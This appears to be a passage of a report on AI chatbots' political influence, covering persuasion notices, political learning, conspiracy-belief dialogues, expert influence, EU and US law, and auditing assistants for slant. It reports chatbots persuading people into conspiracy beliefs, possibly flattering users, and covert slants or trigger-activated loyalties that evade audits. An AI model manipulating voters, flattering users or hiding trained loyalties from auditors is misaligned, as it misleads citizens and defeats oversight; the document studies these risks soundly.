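Participants were paid to take part and could not continue until the longer notice had been on screen for at least ten seconds, yet only 79% correctly remembered it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the notice reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those people, assuming it had no effect on anyone else. If one person in five noticed it in ordinary use, the average reduction would be about 1.7 points, and a chatbot that would otherwise move people by 13 points would still move them by more than 11. People would probably also grow used to a notice they saw every day.

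People who pay little attention to politics may be the least likely to notice a warning, depending on where it appears. A notice inside the conversation reaches everyone who talks to the chatbot, whereas a media literacy course mostly reaches people who sign up for it. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, neither education nor prior knowledge of the policy detectably changed the label's effect on people who read it.

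Limiting a chatbot's speed and message length would protect people without requiring them to notice anything. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human levels of both, it lost its lead over expert debaters. A regulator could impose such limits on campaign chatbots, although a campaign might evade them by sending voters to a general assistant. Extending the limits to general assistants would make those assistants much less useful.

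### Learning from chatbots

An assistant can also make people harder to mislead by teaching them about politics. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 British adults after the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. They then asked other participants to research topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the search engine users.

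In a follow-up experiment, instructing the chatbot to be persuasive had no detectable effect on what people believed. This seems to conflict with the large persuasion experiments. In this one, participants had a research task and chose their own questions, which probably gave the chatbot less control over the conversation. It also used models from 2024.

Taylor and Richey found similar results in the United States in *AI chatbots and political learning*. People who used ChatGPT to look up crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. This suggests that replacing search with an honest chatbot doesn't make voters less informed, but not that it would do much to close the knowledge gap, because researchers told everyone to look something up. In ordinary use, only about 3–4% of chatbot conversations in two large public collections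 concern politics, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share is higher in countries with more restricted media, where a chatbot may replace sources that are hard to reach.

Better educated people are also more likely to use AI assistants. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of American university graduates had used ChatGPT at least once, compared with 18% of adults with no education beyond high school. These figures cover use for any purpose, not only politics.

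Evidence is mixed on who learns most once they start asking. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), the users of a voting-advice chatbot most likely to report learning a lot were those with moderately high political interest, not the highest. Frequent chatbot users also reported learning more. These were users' own impressions, not test scores. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, by Jaidka and Furniturewala, concludes that chatbots can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women. So the least informed might have the most to learn from an assistant and still learn less from it than people who already ask good questions.

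### Changing false beliefs

AI has helped people with firmly held false beliefs more than search engines usually do. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted for at least two months. A general fact-checking article can't be tailored in this way, because its writer can't know which detail convinced each reader.

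Later tests have mostly supported the finding, but their results conflict on whether it matters who people think they are talking to. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations worked about equally well whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study of 554 people in which belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell further when participants thought they were talking with a human.

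The same method can spread false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about, and it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Its ordinary safeguards did little to prevent this. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. Requiring accuracy would give people some protection without any effort from them, but only if the supplier chose to require it or a regulator enforced it.

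### Expert opinion as information or as influence

An assistant that teaches people what experts think also gives those experts more influence. The writer Dan Williams argued in a March 2026 essay that social media had shifted influence from experts to the public, and that language models are shifting it back. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes Williams's description of language models as "a technocratising force" and welcomes the change.

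A *Financial Times* analysis, quoted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, supports part of this claim. It found that all the assistants tested moved people away from extreme positions and towards those of experts. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. This held even when the assistants knew the user's politics.

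Hvylya reports that Williams compares the models to the "intelligence bureaus" that Lippmann wanted experts to run to give officials reliable facts. Unlike those bureaus, an assistant can answer each person's question patiently and without condescension. But Williams also accepts that experts are often biased and wrong, and that society may lose some diversity of opinion if everyone consults similar models. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* adds that chatbots select what to present as consensus and what to dismiss, for reasons that are often unclear. Officials who ask for policy summaries are as exposed to this as voters are.

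The dispute is partly about which questions experts can answer. A transport economist probably knows better than a resident how many drivers would switch to a free bus, but not whether shorter journeys for cleaners justify $40 a year in tax for their neighbours. An AI assistant that only informs people should change their support for free buses mainly by changing their beliefs about the effects. Residents who agree on the effects but have different priorities should still disagree about the policy. If an assistant changed people's support without changing their factual beliefs, or made their priorities more alike, that would be the technocratic influence critics fear. Researchers could test for this by measuring factual beliefs, priorities and support separately, before and after a conversation with the assistant.

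It would also help to study questions on which experts have interests of their own. An AI that leans towards scientists on vaccine safety is easy to defend, but one that leans just as strongly towards AI companies on whether they should pay for the harm their products cause would look much more like a tool of manipulation.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for acceptable influence. In these polls, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. In the study, 4,088 Americans discussed proposals from earlier deliberative polls with one of six leading models, which were not instructed to persuade. On average, their opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the earlier polls. People who had chatted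 about travel showed no such pattern.

However, the deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by about 0.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the chatbots did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear. The chatbots and the polls shifted opinions in the same direction, but this can't settle the dispute about experts, because experts also chose the briefing material for the polls. If that material favoured the experts' priorities, an assistant with the same lean would shift opinions in the same direction as the polls.

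The six models had very similar effects on opinion, despite coming from rival companies. This is evidence against a company secretly steering its own users, at least on these topics. But it also means that asking a second assistant may provide little protection, because both could make the same mistake.

Some scholars think this standard focuses on the wrong thing. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to deliberation and too little to lasting groups of citizens and how they shape collective behaviour. For example, an assistant could teach a million tenants about housing law in private conversations without helping them form a tenants' association.

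### Hearing the other side

Hearing opposing arguments can protect people whether or not experts agree. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault showed in 2004 that people who heard an issue presented in one way tended to move towards that view, whereas people who heard competing presentations were more likely to choose the side that matched their existing principles. For example, a resident who dislikes taxes and hears only that free buses would make the air cleaner may come to support them, but would probably stay opposed after also hearing about the cost.

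A small experiment, with 83 participants in three groups, is consistent with this. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 59% of those who talked with a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion (16 people), compared with 31% of those who talked with a balanced one (9 people). Fewer changes of opinion aren't necessarily better, since some of the original opinions may have been badly informed.

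Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2010 that when days or weeks separate two opposing messages, most people are influenced more by the later one, because the effect of the first has faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were the exception. Someone who barely follows an issue is therefore likely to be swayed by whoever reaches them last, so rival campaigns would protect them only if both could reach them shortly before they voted.

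The opponents would also need comparable tools. If one side used an AI and the other used professional canvassers, and one effect simply subtracted from the other, someone who talked to both would end up about 6 points closer to the AI's side. The large persuasion experiments didn't test this, because each conversation had only one persuader.

Checking a second source also takes effort that inattentive people seldom make. An assistant could do some of that work by presenting the best opposing argument without being asked, but the user would still depend on the assistant's supplier to choose that argument fairly.

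### What the law covers

The European Union has the broadest relevant law. Article 5 of its AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers systems that distort decisions in this way even if the supplier didn't intend them to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

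Proving a breach in an election would be hard. A selection of true facts may not count as a deceptive technique, and it isn't obvious that voting for a different party harms the voter. A false claim that polling stations had closed would be a stronger case, because it could stop someone from voting.

Article 5 separately bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". Low political knowledge probably doesn't count as such a situation by itself. The Act's examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. The same reasoning would exclude low political knowledge, since well-off, educated people can also know little about politics. If a system targeted very poor people because they knew little about an issue,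 their poverty might bring it under the ban, but it would still have to distort their behaviour and be likely to cause significant harm.

The Act also classes AI intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which will bring duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties don't apply yet, and a general assistant may fall outside the category because its supplier doesn't intend it for that purpose. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required suppliers to tell people when they are talking to an AI, a notice that made no difference in the British experiment.

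The EU's regulation on political advertising comes closer to requiring disclosure of purpose. Advertisements must name their sponsor and explain any targeting based on personal data, and such targeting is allowed online only with the person's explicit consent. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in 2025 rather than comply, so the rules also reduced political advertising. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots and suggest extending its approach to them.

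More than half of American states have laws on AI in campaigns, but these mostly concern *deepfakes*, realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. They typically require a disclaimer or ban deceptive fakes for a set period before an election. Such laws are vulnerable to free-speech challenges, and a federal judge struck down one of California's in 2025. Another California law bans using an online bot to influence a vote while misleading people about whether it is human. Under that law, a campaign can still use a bot to argue for anything if it discloses that the bot is not human. None of these rules would stop a supplier from tilting its assistant's answers about free buses.

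### What an audit can find

Outsiders can audit both search engines and AI assistants for political slant. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections* (2026) tested both on European and American elections, using questions that named no party and revealed no preference. The share of search results that mentioned politicians or parties ranged from 7% for Bing in the EU to 59% for Google in the United States. The language models refused to answer some questions, which makes them harder to compare. A refusal might be neutral, or it might help whichever side benefits from voters knowing less.

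Audits can detect quite small changes that affect every user. Suppose half of an assistant's answers about free buses lean in favour of them, and the supplier raises that to 53%. Auditors who asked roughly 4,400 questions before the change and 4,400 after it would have an 80% chance of detecting it, and software could send those questions cheaply. But if the supplier made the change for only one user in fifty, the overall share would rise by just 0.06 percentage points. Auditors who sampled users at random would then need about 11 million questions before the change and 11 million after it for the same chance of detecting it.

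Audits might also sample the wrong users. A new test account has no history, so it wouldn't show what an assistant tells someone it has talked to for two years. Volunteers can ask questions from their own accounts, as the Princeton researchers' participants did, but they probably follow politics more closely than average. A monthly audit could also easily have missed the update to Grok that was active for 16 hours.

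Auditors can spot an omission only if they already know what is missing. They could list the main facts about free buses, including the trial that ran over budget, and count how often each one appears. This works for well-documented controversies but much less well for a new story that few people have heard about.

A model's answers alone can't show whether a slant is deliberate. To find that out, auditors would need the model's standing instructions, the rules given to the people who rate its answers, and records of who changed them and why. Even then, they could miss a loyalty trained into the model that only a rare phrase activates. Inside access also makes auditors dependent on the company they are inspecting, especially if it chooses and pays them. Outside tests are less thorough, but the company can't end them by dismissing the auditor.
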